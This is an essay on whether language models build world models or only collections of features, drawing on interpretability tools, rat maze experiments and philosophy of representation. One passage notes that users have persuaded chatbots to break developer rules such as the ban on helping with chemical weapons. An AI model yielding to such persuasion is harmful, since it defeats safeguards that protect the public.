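# How to tell whether a language model has a world model or only a collection of features

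## The question, and what can be observed inside a language model

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and predict how it continues. Their basic training consists of predicting the next word or piece of a word, yet they give directions, keep track of who did what in a story and play board games. Researchers disagree about what models learn from this training. Some think that a model builds a small replica of the things the text describes and uses it to make predictions. Others think that it learns a huge number of unconnected rules of thumb, each of which works in a narrow range of cases.

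In 1943, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting (Quanta Magazine, *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*). AI researchers call this a world model, but they disagree about what one must include. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), Yann LeCun describes it as something that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that follows. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that a network represent the current state in some non-trivial way. They also report heated conversations in which nobody could identify the source of the disagreement.

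A *world model* is a set of internal states whose relations to one another match the relations in some domain, and which the system uses because they match. A *feature inventory* is a set of internal signals that each respond to one property, with no usable record of how the properties relate. Work in cognitive science gives a fuller account of what "match" and "use" require, but this rough distinction is enough to follow the dispute.

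### Who has said what

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the best-known case for world models in March 2023, in a conversation with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he argues that a network has to learn something about the process that produced its training text to compress the text's statistical correlations really well, though he grants that it seems to learn only the correlations. He calls text "a projection of the world". His example is a detective novel that breaks off just as the detective is about to name the culprit, where predicting the next word requires having followed the plot.

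This argument shows that a world model would help with prediction, but not that training produces one, since enough shortcuts will also get most words right. Still, Quanta Magazine lists Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah, two other prominent neural-network researchers, as holding much the same view as Sutskever. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *Does AI understand the world* that language models build models of the world complex enough for him to say they understand it "to some extent". An experiment on the board game Othello persuaded him.

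Emily Bender and colleagues took the opposing view in a 2021 paper, which called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch likely word sequences together without grasping what they mean. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe and reject the simplest version of this view, in which a language model is a vastly enlarged word-counting program. It has tallied how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a", and it continues the phrase accordingly. Other sceptics think the models do more than count words. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) that LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, of Arizona State University, attribute the models' success largely to "approximate retrieval" from a huge memorised store.

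According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models by means other than language models, and in July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. In the conversation with James Manyika, he argues more specifically that a pure language model cannot set itself a target state and search for the actions that lead there. He says its makers must therefore train it for every situation it may meet, and some questions always fall outside the training set. He makes an exception for systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, since he no longer counts those as pure language models.

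The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in June 2025 that language models never acquire proper world models of anything. His main example in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* is chess. When asked whether a queen can jump over a knight, ChatGPT correctly said no and explained why, but it made that move during a game. The example illustrates that a model can state a rule and fail to follow it, although newer models may not repeat this error.

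In a 2022 survey cited by Mitchell, researchers in language processing were almost evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could ever "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Understanding language is not quite the same as having a world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), Mitchell concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still missing. More than a year later, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) still describes the evidence as inconsistent from one domain to the next.

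Beckmann and Queloz think the two camps may both be partly right. They argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one network, so investigators should ask which mechanism does a given job in a given model. That is a better question than whether language models "have" world models, and one they can hope to answer.

### A town with four junctions

A town with four junctions shows what the two camps disagree about. The junctions, A, B, C and D, lie at the corners of a square, and four streets run along its sides: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A. The town is the *domain*. "The taxi is at A" is one of its *states*, and "driving along A–B takes the taxi from A to B" is a *transition*. There are twelve possible trips, one from each junction to each of the other three. When two routes are equally short, drivers take the one whose middle junction comes first in the alphabet, so they go from A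 to C through B.

System 1 stores a table with the correct route for each of the twelve trips and looks up the one it needs. System 2 stores a list of the four streets and a procedure for finding routes, but no routes. It starts at the origin, finds the junctions one street away, then those two streets away, and stops when it reaches the destination. For the trip from A to C, it finds B and D one street away, then C one street beyond either. It then applies the drivers' custom to choose the route through B.

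Now the town closes the street between B and C, and someone tells both systems. System 2 deletes that street from its list and works out routes the same way as before. System 1 can't make this change because it has no entries for streets.

| Trip | Both systems before the closure | System 1 after | System 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | A–B–C | A–B–C (blocked) | A–D–C |
| C to A | C–B–A | C–B–A (blocked) | C–D–A |
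| B to C | B–C | B–C (blocked) | B–A–D–C |
| C to B | C–B | C–B (blocked) | C–D–A–B |
| The other eight | Correct | Unchanged, correct | Unchanged, correct |

Before the closure, an observer who sees only the answers can conclude that each system contains enough information to produce twelve correct routes, but not how it produces them. More questions would not help, because there are only twelve trips to ask about. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

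After the closure, the observer can tell the two systems apart, but only by testing at least one of the four affected trips out of the twelve. System 1's blocked routes show that it is not working from an up-to-date list of streets. It might still contain an accurate list but misread it, or lose track of where the taxi is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes failed in this way, giving faulty directions despite having a faithful internal map.

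System 2's detours rule out the twelve-entry table but not a bigger one. A table of sixty entries would cover the open town and every closure of a single street. A table would be an impractical way to navigate a large town, but language models have room for a great many entries. Quanta Magazine describes "untold sackfuls" of rules of thumb in their trillions of parameters, so the objection that a table would be too big is weaker for them than for most machines.

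Mitchell describes a scale, due to the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, on which both systems can be placed. The scale rises from a look-up table to a map, then to an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system with moving planets), and finally to a simulator that can answer what would happen if the Sun were heavier. System 2's list of streets is a map. A map is useful only to something that can read it, and in System 2 the route-finding procedure does this. It is far less obvious what does this inside a language model, and Mitchell calls the general problem "still ill-understood".

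### Why it matters which one it is

Developers test a model on a limited sample of situations and then release it for use in others. If the model works like System 2, a good test record is some reason to expect it to behave sensibly after a change. If it works like System 1, the record is evidence about trips like those in the test, but little evidence about others. Li and colleagues think the crucial question in the debate is often whether good performance has any chance of carrying over beyond the test.

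Older systems show that good performance on familiar inputs can be misleading. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions and did well on pictures like those in its training set. Its makers then noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in their data more often had a ruler beside them. Another network played the video game Breakout with apparent skill until researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels. Mitchell says language models are much less brittle, but the Manhattan network gave near-perfect directions only until researchers blocked one per cent of the streets at random, when its performance "cratered", according to Quanta Magazine.

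Marcus extends this concern to safety. Users have persuaded chatbots to break standing instructions from developers, such as never to help with chemical weapons. He attributes this to the lack of a world model that would connect the words of the instruction to the current conversation. That may be part of the reason, but a system with an excellent model of the conversation could also break the instruction if its training had made it too compliant.

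### Looking inside

The observer in the town had only answers to go on, but researchers who have a language model's files can also record every number the network computes and change any of them. Understanding what these numbers represent requires a few technical concepts, which Beckmann and Queloz introduce more fully.

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every possible next token a probability, which is called *next-token prediction*. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it processes its input, to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure rewards correct predictions however the network arrives at them, so it favors neither tables nor maps.

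Today's well-known language models are *transformers*, a design in which the text passes through a stack of *layers*. Each token enters as a list of numbers. Every layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

new list = old list + the layer's contribution

The running list at each token position is the *residual stream*. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and other layers transform what is already at the position. The word "bank" starts with a list that fits both a lender and a riverside. If "mud" and "fish" came earlier, attention layers add information from those words, and the list shifts towards the riverside meaning. After the last layer, the network turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

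A network's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each text. In a network that had learned the four-junction town, the weights would store knowledge of the streets, and the activations would represent the current trip.

A list of a thousand numbers can be pictured as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Much current research assumes that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in that space, and such a direction is called a *feature*. Researchers measure how strongly a feature is present by projecting the activations onto its direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge is mentioned in English,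 mentioned in another language or shown in a picture.

A language model has far more things to represent than it has dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly so, and networks appear to use this to represent extra features. This is called *superposition*, and it causes interference between features. If two features lie at an angle θ, activating one at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos θ on the other, which is 0 at 90 degrees, about 0.09 at 85 degrees, and 0.5 at 60 degrees. Superposition still works because only a few features matter in any one passage, so the false readings mostly stay small. It also means that a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many features, so nobody can work out what the model represents by examining neurons one at a time.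 Beckmann and Queloz add that superposition is a working hypothesis that may turn out to be wrong.

Three tools do most of the work of looking inside:

- A *probe* is a small predictor that researchers train to read a chosen property, such as the junction where a taxi stands, from the activations. Since the probe is too simple to work out much by itself, high accuracy suggests that the information was already there, as The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics* explains.
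- A *feature dictionary* is a large set of directions that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, learns from the activations without being told what to look for. Researchers then work out what each entry responds to by collecting the texts that activate it most.
- An *intervention* is a deliberate change to the activations during a run, made to see what changes in the output. When Anthropic's researchers forced the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

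Suppose an investigator applied these tools to network versions of the two navigators. A probe could read the origin and destination from System 1 as easily as from System 2, because System 1 needs both to look up a route in its table. A feature dictionary might well list a signal for each of A, B, C and D in both systems, but a list of such signals, however long, would not record that a street joins B to C and that none joins A to C. An intervention could reveal the difference. In System 2, removing the single item for the street B–C changes four routes at once, each to the correct detour. System 1 has no such item, and changing one entry in its table changes only one route.

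## How cognitive science separates models from detectors

Psychologists faced the observer's problem long before language models existed. A rat that runs a maze without mistakes may know its layout or only which way to turn at each corner, and its correct runs look the same either way. Closing a street told the two navigators in the town apart, and in the 1940s psychologists tried much the same thing on rats.

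Craik's small-scale model is a good description of what researchers hoped to find in language models. The parts of a model in his sense have to relate to one another in much the same way as the parts of the thing it models, and the model has to work in a similar way, but it need not look like that thing. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but traces the rise and fall of the tide.

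### Rats in a blocked maze

The psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats learn more than sequences of turns. In experiments on *latent learning*, hungry rats wandered through a maze that contained no food and seemed to learn little. When the experimenters then put food at the end, the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had always found food there. They had evidently learned something about the maze without a reward, though remembering which corridors were dead ends might be enough to explain the result.

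A harder test followed in 1946, when Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a runway through several right-angled turns to some food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reports that the only light in the room was a desk lamp behind the food. After each rat had completed five runs, the experimenters turned the old route into a dead end and added 18 paths that fanned out from the table like the rays of the sun, which gave the *sunburst maze* its name. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 per cent) ran to the end of path 6, and nine chose the next most popular path. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve paths the experimenters counted, each path would have drawn about 8 per cent of them.

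Tolman concluded that rats form what he later called a *cognitive map*. The idea became famous as an early break with the view that animals learn only responses to stimuli. But Delmore argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that reading Tolman's 1948 article through later psychology badly distorts it.

The shortcut result has mostly failed to replicate. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) reports that when Gentry, Brown and Kaplan repeated the experiment in 1947, none of their rats took path 6, and 37.5 per cent took one of the two paths nearest the blocked route. After nine extra training runs, rats still avoided path 6. Duvelle and Grieves examined 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found that the animals took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent. In 32 per cent the animals favoured paths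 beside the old route, and in 26 per cent they showed no preference.

Even a successful shortcut can be explained without a map. The lamp stayed near the goal during Tolman's test, so his rats could have run towards the light. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for 60 people. By Kim's tabulation, 4 of the 20 people who had a light above the goal took path 6, against 1 of the 20 who had only diffuse lighting. Turning habits may also affect which path a rat takes. Young and colleagues found in 1967 that rats favoured the right-hand paths after a training route with more right turns than left, and that this preference disappeared when the route included an added left turn. In Tolman's own experiment, paths 5 and 7 also led close to the food, so rats with a map should have chosen them fairly often,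 but only about 10 per cent took either one.

Other animals may be better at finding shortcuts. Kim cites a 2020 study in which bats flew home along straight routes that were new to them, but notes that they may have used a landmark the researchers did not know about. A correct shortcut is therefore weak evidence of a map until the experimenter has ruled out beacons and habits.

Recordings from inside the brain are harder to explain away. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, now called *place cells*, that each fire mainly when the animal is in one particular area. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so their joint activity mirrors the distances between places. These cells do not sit next to each other in the brain, as Artiga explains in *Understanding Structural Representations*, so the hippocampus contains no picture of the room.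 Before a rat runs along a path, its place cells can fire in the same order as they will during the run. Many philosophers suppose that rats compare such sequences to find the shortest route, which would be very close to what Craik had in mind.

### Detectors, and what is wrong with them

A single place cell doesn't need a map to fire when an animal is in one corner of a box, much as a smoke alarm goes off in smoke. Philosophers call this kind of internal state a *detector*, a receptor or an indicator, and the best-known account of it is Fred Dretske's.

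His account has two parts. An internal state S *indicates* a condition C if C is more probable when S occurs than it is in general:

P(C | S) > P(C)

Suppose that a fly is within a frog's reach 2 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the time when a certain cell in the frog's visual system fires. The firing indicates flies because it makes a fly more likely. For the firing to represent flies, Dretske also required that something had recruited the cell because of what its firing indicates. Natural selection did this by wiring the cell to the frog's tongue, and learning or deliberate design can also recruit a state. Because selection recruited the cell for flies, Dretske can call it a mistake when the cell fires at a small flying pellet.

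Much talk about neural networks fits this account. Facchin notes in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that researchers often describe a unit in a network as representing whatever input drives it most strongly. In this sense, a feature inventory is a large collection of detectors recruited by training.

Dretske's account counts too many things as representations. William Ramsey described this problem in 2007 as the *job-description challenge*. Anyone who calls an internal state a representation must say what it is about and show that it functions as a representation inside the system. A thermostat contains a strip made of two metals, which bends as the room warms and switches the furnace off. The strip indicates temperature, and engineers put it there for that reason, but we can fully explain the thermostat by describing how the strip bends and works the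 switch, without calling the strip a representation. A gun's firing pin also satisfies both parts of Dretske's account. If the pin is touching the cartridge, someone has probably pulled the trigger, and gunmakers include the pin because its position depends on the trigger. But saying that the pin represents the trigger doesn't help explain how the gun works.

Robert Rupert, another philosopher, defends detectors by arguing that those in a mind take part in distinctively cognitive processing. Facchin replies that Rupert never clearly says what makes processing cognitive. Ramsey, and many others since, looked to maps for a better candidate.

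### Matching relations, and why a match is cheap

A map works because the relations between its marks match the relations between places. Artiga, following the philosopher Nicholas Shea, defines such a match precisely. Take a set of internal states with some relation R among them, and a set of things in the world with some relation D among them. A *relation-preserving map* is a function f that assigns a thing in the world to each internal state, so that for every pair of states s and t:

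R(s, t) if and only if D(f(s), f(t))

Three of the town's junctions can illustrate the definition. Streets join A to B and B to C, but no street joins A to C. Somebody draws three marks, a, b and c, with lines from a to b and from b to c. Let f assign A to a, B to b and C to c, let R be "a line joins them" and let D be "a street joins them". The drawing preserves the relation because, for all three pairs, a line joins two marks exactly when a street joins the corresponding junctions. If the second line ran from a to c instead, the drawing would be wrong about two pairs, since it would show a street between A and C that does not exist and omit the one between B and C.

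The definition needs "if and only if" because, if it required only that every line correspond to a street, a sheet with three marks and no lines would pass. The choice of f also matters. Swapping A and C leaves the drawing just as accurate, so the match alone cannot determine which end of the drawing stands for which junction.

Relation-preserving mappings are also very easy to find. Three people in a queue match the three junctions perfectly, even though the queue is not a map of anything. The first person is next to the second and the second is next to the third, but the first is not next to the third. An investigator who is free to choose the relation can find a match between almost any two sets of things.

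Shea makes the same point with vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher up than snakes. Suppose the pitch of the calls happened to follow the same order. The calls would then preserve a relation among the predators, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and do not use the order. Shea therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence. The relations among its internal states must affect later processing or behaviour, and that effect must help explain how the system succeeds.

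The primary visual cortex may be a real case of a match that the brain doesn't use. Its cells are arranged in roughly the same way as the parts of the visual field they respond to, so it looks more like a map than the hippocampus does. According to one hypothesis that Artiga discusses, this arrangement only saves energy, by keeping strongly connected cells close together. If that is right, moving the cells while keeping their connections would leave vision as good as before. An orderly layout in a brain or in a network's activations therefore doesn't prove that any other part of the system uses that layout.

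### Similarity as a cause of success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, define the exploitation of similarity in a way that an experimenter could measure. X is the degree of similarity between the internal structure and its target, and Y is how well the system performs its task. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, changing X through an intervention that affects Y only through X would change Y. A system exploits the similarity if raising X raises Y and lowering X lowers Y.

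They imagine an experimenter who lets a rat learn a maze and then distorts the pattern of joint activity among its place cells. If the rat navigates by that pattern, it should find food less often as the distortion increases.

It might seem simpler to say that the internal structure causes success, and to leave similarity out. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that changing the structure changes what the animal *does*, but whether it then does better or worse depends on the maze as well. System 2, the navigator with a list of four streets, shows why they are right. Deleting B–C from its list has opposite effects in the open town and in the town where that street is closed:

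| System 2's list | Town | Correct routes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| All four streets | All four open | 12 |
| Without B–C | All four open | 8 |
| All four streets | B–C closed | 8 |
| Without B–C | B–C closed | 12 |

An investigator who recorded the match between list and town could always predict whether performance would rise or fall, but recording only the deletion would not be enough. The size of the effect also varies. In the open town, deleting one random street leaves an average of 8 correct routes, and deleting two leaves about 4.7.

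More similarity is not always better. A map that showed every paving stone would be useless, and a statistical model that fit all the noise in its data would predict badly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore claim only that success rises with similarity within a certain range. Facchin raises a harder case, citing research that suggests people with a slightly too optimistic view of their future do better than people with an accurate one. Those beliefs help *because* they are inaccurate, yet they are surely representations. So a link between accuracy and success is good evidence that a system uses a model, but a system could have a model without showing this link.

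Gładziejewski and Miłkowski then give two marks that separate structural representations from detectors.

The first is the role of relations. In an ordinary thermostat, the metal strip's shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 34 than to its shape at 17. Suppose instead that its shape at 33 were closer to its shape at 17. The thermostat would still work as long as each shape occurred at the right temperature and set the furnace correctly, so the relations among the shapes don't matter. They do matter in a map, because nobody could find their way with one if the relations among its points were scrambled.

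The second mark of a model is that control starts inside the system. When someone walks a familiar route by reacting to what she passes, turning left at the church and then right at the second crossing, the streets control her walk. A newcomer following a satellite navigation system depends instead on what happens inside the device. Because processing on a structural representation can run by itself, it can also run when its target is absent. Someone can use a digital map to plan next month's trip, or to consider a route she will never take.

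For a structure to count as a model, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski require more than control from inside the system: the internal process must change the structure, the system must use the outcome, and the outcome must be useful to the degree that the process resembles what would really happen. They also expect models to be combined with detectors, as satellite navigation combines a map with a receiver, because a model with no detectors to correct it would soon diverge from the world.

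Gładziejewski's own account, in earlier papers, is stricter still, and Facchin chose it as his target for that reason. It has four conditions:

1. The internal structure is similar to its target.
2. The system exploits that similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The structure can do its work without causal contact with the target. In the strong version, the whole system is out of contact.
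4. The system can detect when the structure is in error.

Ordinary maps meet all four conditions. They match the terrain, travellers use that match to find their way, people can plan trips with them from home, and a traveller who keeps getting lost learns that the map is wrong.

### Do detectors qualify after all?

Several philosophers think this attempt to separate models from detectors fails. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that even the oil light on a dashboard preserves a relation, though a very simple one. It is the same kind of instrument as a fuel gauge and differs only in having fewer states.

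Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, also conclude that models and detectors differ in degree. Their example is a series of spring scales. The first spring stretches by a centimetre for every full gram hung on it, the next for every two grams, the next for every four, and so on, until the last one moves just once, at 100 kilograms. The first spring is a measuring instrument, with many states that mirror many weights, and the last is a switch, or detector. Nothing in the series marks the point at which the springs' states stop resembling the weights.

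They also object that the argument from success applies to detectors. If the frog's cell stops corresponding to flies, the frog goes hungry, so its success depends on a correspondence too. Facchin makes the same point about the firing pin, since a gun becomes less reliable as the pin's position corresponds less closely to the trigger's. These replies are correct on this point, so an experiment that degrades an internal signal and then finds worse performance has not shown that the system uses relations.

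Nirshberg and Shapiro are not persuaded by the odd thermostat strip either. They compare it to a square pattern stored in a grid of cells, some on and some off. If the grid is rearranged into a single row, the square seems to disappear, but a process that has each cell's original row and column can still recover it. The strip's shapes may likewise look scrambled only to someone without the key. But if the key just lists a separate response for each shape, the relations among the shapes play no part in producing the response. Those relations matter only if the process uses them, as when it works out from the rows and columns which cells are neighbours. An investigator can try to find out which of these a system does by examining its machinery.

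Facchin's attack is the most thorough, because he tries to show that detectors can meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions. For the first two, he argues that a thermostat exploits a match between two sequences, the temperatures and the shapes of its strip. If the temperature goes from cool to warm to hot, a working strip must pass through the corresponding shapes in the same order, and a strip that got the order wrong would set the furnace wrongly.

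That match is real, but it adds nothing to detection, because if the strip has the right shape at every moment, its shapes also occur in the right order. An experimenter couldn't scramble the order while keeping each shape paired with its temperature, so the order can't be tested separately. Facchin says the match holds purely because the strip indicates temperature. In System 2, however, an experimenter can delete the street between B and C from the list and leave every signal for a junction working.

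For the third condition, Facchin describes a robot built to follow a moving target. When the target is out of sight, random activity in one of the robot's detectors makes it spin round and look, so its behaviour is triggered internally and concerns something absent. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's requirements for offline use exclude this case, though, because the noise does not change over time as the target's movements do. A second robot, which is harder to dismiss, learns how its senses and movements go together and acts on the difference between the input it receives and the input its other senses lead it to expect. Facchin says that its detectors meet all four conditions while it searches a T-shaped maze for a reward.

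Facchin also imagines a smoke alarm for a building where fires leave heavy, poisonous fumes on the floor, out of reach of the ceiling sensor. An engineer adds a capacitor that charges during a fire and then slowly discharges, which keeps the alarm ringing for a while after the fire is out. Longer fires produce more fumes and more charge, so the charge varies with the amount of fumes even though they never touch the device. With a timer and a temperature strip to catch false alarms, the capacitor meets all four conditions for being a representation. Facchin thinks it is obviously just a battery, and that the four conditions therefore fail to pick out representations.

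One could answer that the capacitor is a model, though about the poorest one possible, with one quantity that falls as another falls. Facchin rejects this because the timer and strip don't change how the capacitor works, so they cannot turn it into a representation. This is a good objection to the fourth condition but a weaker one to the idea of a model, because a system can model a single quantity and still lack anything like a list of streets.

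Artiga thinks that the two sides have partly been arguing about different definitions. Detectors count as models, as Morgan and the others claim, if a system only has to use its individual states and a correspondence helps explain why each state occurs at the right time. Many detectors don't count if the system has to use the *relations* among the states. For example, some crickets have a hearing cell that fires fast when a bat's ultrasound is present and slowly when it is not. If an experimenter changed the ratio between the two firing rates from 50 to 100, but kept each rate tied to its condition, the cricket would escape from bats just as well, so it doesn't use the relation between the rates.

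This stricter definition still includes simple cases. Bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar depend on a link between two internal states, and they do better when that link matches a lasting connection in the world. Artiga therefore considers also requiring that some component respond to the relation itself, that the system perform varied operations on the structure, and that it use the structure offline. Rats' cognitive maps appear to meet all three requirements.

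He doubts that this is enough to make structural representation a natural kind. The added requirements may account for most of the difference between models and detectors, and a system can meet one requirement without meeting the others. An animal's internal clock, for instance, can keep time for days without outside light, yet it may be no more than a detector of the time of day. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that structural representations range from very simple to very sophisticated.

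If the difference is one of degree, there may be no exact point at which a detector becomes a model. An investigator can still ask how many relations a structure preserves, whether anything uses those relations, and what happens when they are wrong. The answers for the 100-kilogram switch are very different from those for a street map, however one classifies the cases in between.

### Six criteria

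These arguments yield six criteria for a world model, each of which an investigator can test separately.

*Decodability*, which comes from Dretske, requires that the states of the domain can be decoded from the internal states more accurately than suitable controls allow. *Relational match*, which comes from Craik and from Shea's definition, requires that relations among the internal states mirror relations in the domain, including the transitions from one state to another. *Use*, which comes from Shea, requires that later processing depend on those relations among the internal states.

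*Success dependence* is Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's link between X and Y. *Offline use* requires that the system can run the structure for absent, future or hypothetical situations. It comes from their second mark and from the place cells that fire in sequence before a run. *Reuse across tasks* comes from Tolman, whose rats were supposed to have learned the maze without reward and then used that knowledge to find food, or to have learned one route and then worked out another.

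The list omits Gładziejewski's fourth condition, error detection. Facchin points out that the condition's only clear justification is that it excludes awkward examples. Also, a system that fails cannot always determine whether its map was wrong or it misread an accurate one.

| Criterion | System 1 (table of twelve routes) | System 2 (list of four streets) |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | Yes | Yes |
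| Relational match | Yes, until the street closes | Yes, once someone reports the closure |
| Use | No | Yes |
| Success dependence | Only one trip at a time | Yes |
| Offline use | Partly | Yes |
| Reuse across tasks | No | For detours; other tasks need another procedure |

System 1 is a table that can give the route for a trip nobody is taking yet. This is a limited form of offline use, because the table cannot be used to test the effect of a closure. Its performance depends on the accuracy of its entries, but each entry affects only its own trip.

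System 1's score for relational match is the most instructive. Eight of the system's twelve entries give a route along a single street, and together those eight contain the complete street plan of the open town. An investigator could therefore extract an accurate map from System 1, but would be wrong to conclude that System 1 uses it to navigate.

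## Stating the claim so that it can fail

A claim that a language model "has a world model" is hard to refute if its defender can decide afterwards which domain the world model covers. *From Tokens to States* (2026) contains an extreme case. It defines a world model, as is common in AI, as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and action. If the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the rule appends that token to the text, then every language model fits the definition, including one that produces gibberish. The paper concludes that language models are a special case of world models, but one could equally conclude that the definition rules nothing out until somebody names the domain.

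Researchers in different fields judge world models by different standards, so they can each report progress without having measured the same thing. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its pictures look, while someone who trains game-playing systems asks whether it improves the systems' scores.

An investigator therefore has to fix six things before running a test. Suppose a network reads taxi logs from the town with four junctions. Each log gives a starting junction and then a series of moves: "on" takes the taxi to the next junction in the order A, B, C, D and round to A again, and "back" takes it to the previous one. The log ends with the word "fee" if the taxi stops at C or D, where the council charges for stopping, and "free" if it stops at A or B. The network has learned to predict this last word. A claim about it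 could read as follows:

- Domain: the position of one taxi in the town.
- States: at A, at B, at C, at D.
- Relations: the four streets, and the moves that take the taxi along them.
- Part of the network: the residual stream after one chosen layer, at the latest move in the log.
- Inputs: logs of up to ten moves.
- Failure: the claim is false if a simple reader cannot find the junction there, if "on" does not turn the internal state for A into the one for B, or if changing the state from B to C leaves the prediction at "free".

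People most often leave out the last item, and without it they can respond to any bad result by trying another layer or another set of inputs.

### Two paths to the same answer

The definition by Li and colleagues covers much of this list. It starts with a *world* W, which can be anything that produces data. An *observation function* α turns W into the network's input X, and the network turns X into an output Y. Z is the network's activations at a chosen point in the middle. The first part of the network, f₁, maps X to Z, and the second part, f₂, maps Z to Y. In a transformer, Z can be the activations at all token positions after a given layer.

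The *world model* M is a simplified version of W. A modelling function φ takes the world to M, and a reading function g takes the activations to M. Z contains the world model if, for every state w of the world,

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. One can locate the robot on a floor plan by looking at the room, or by passing the camera's picture through the first half of the network and reading the location from the activations. The network contains the floor-plan model if both methods give the same location.

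In the town, the log "start A, on, on, back" describes a taxi going from A to B, on to C and back to B, so φ gives B. On the other path, the network processes the log and the reader g extracts a junction from its activations, which should also be B. Real networks rarely match exactly, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and what counts as good depends on the case.

The test cannot fail if g can be any function. An investigator could pick g at random and define φ as the output of the longer path, and the two paths would agree by construction. Fixing M in advance doesn't solve the problem. The activations may still contain the whole log, and a g powerful enough to add up the moves will output B even if the network never worked out the position. Li and colleagues therefore require that φ and g each come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand. For g this usually means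 linear functions. Where W is too messy for mathematics, φ can be something a person can describe, such as whether a review is positive.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm perfectly with any deep network. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The experiments tested alignment by changing the activations and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted, so intervening on a network does not remove the need to restrict the mapping.

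Another advantage of a simple reader is that if a linear reader can find the junction, the later layers of the network probably could too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains this with a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but a child's failure would say little about whether an adult could follow them, since the clues might just be too hard for a child.

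### Ruling out trivial models

Even with simple functions, the two paths can agree for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude these.

A world model is *learned* if no function as simple as g can read M directly from the input X. Two moves are enough to show that the taxi logs meet this condition. From A, "on, on" and "back, back" lead to C, while "on, back" and "back, on" lead back to A. A linear function of the log gives each word in each position a fixed number of points in favour of C over A and adds them up. Between them, the two logs that end at C contain the same words in the same positions as the two that end at A, so the two pairs must have equal totals. But to distinguish C from A, the function would have to give the first pair a positive total and the second a negative one. No linear function of the log can do this, so if one succeeds on the activations,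 the network has done part of the computation. If the driver wrote down the junction after every move, a linear function could read it directly from the log, and the same success would show nothing about the network.

Structure in the input is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues point out that a table of how often words occur near one another already contains a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. They also cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. If n numbers describe the state of a system and an observer sees only one measurement at a time, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive measurements contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. Two numbers, angle and speed, describe a swinging pendulum, so five successive readings are generally enough. A network trained on such readings could seem to have discovered the hidden dynamics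 when they were already in its input.

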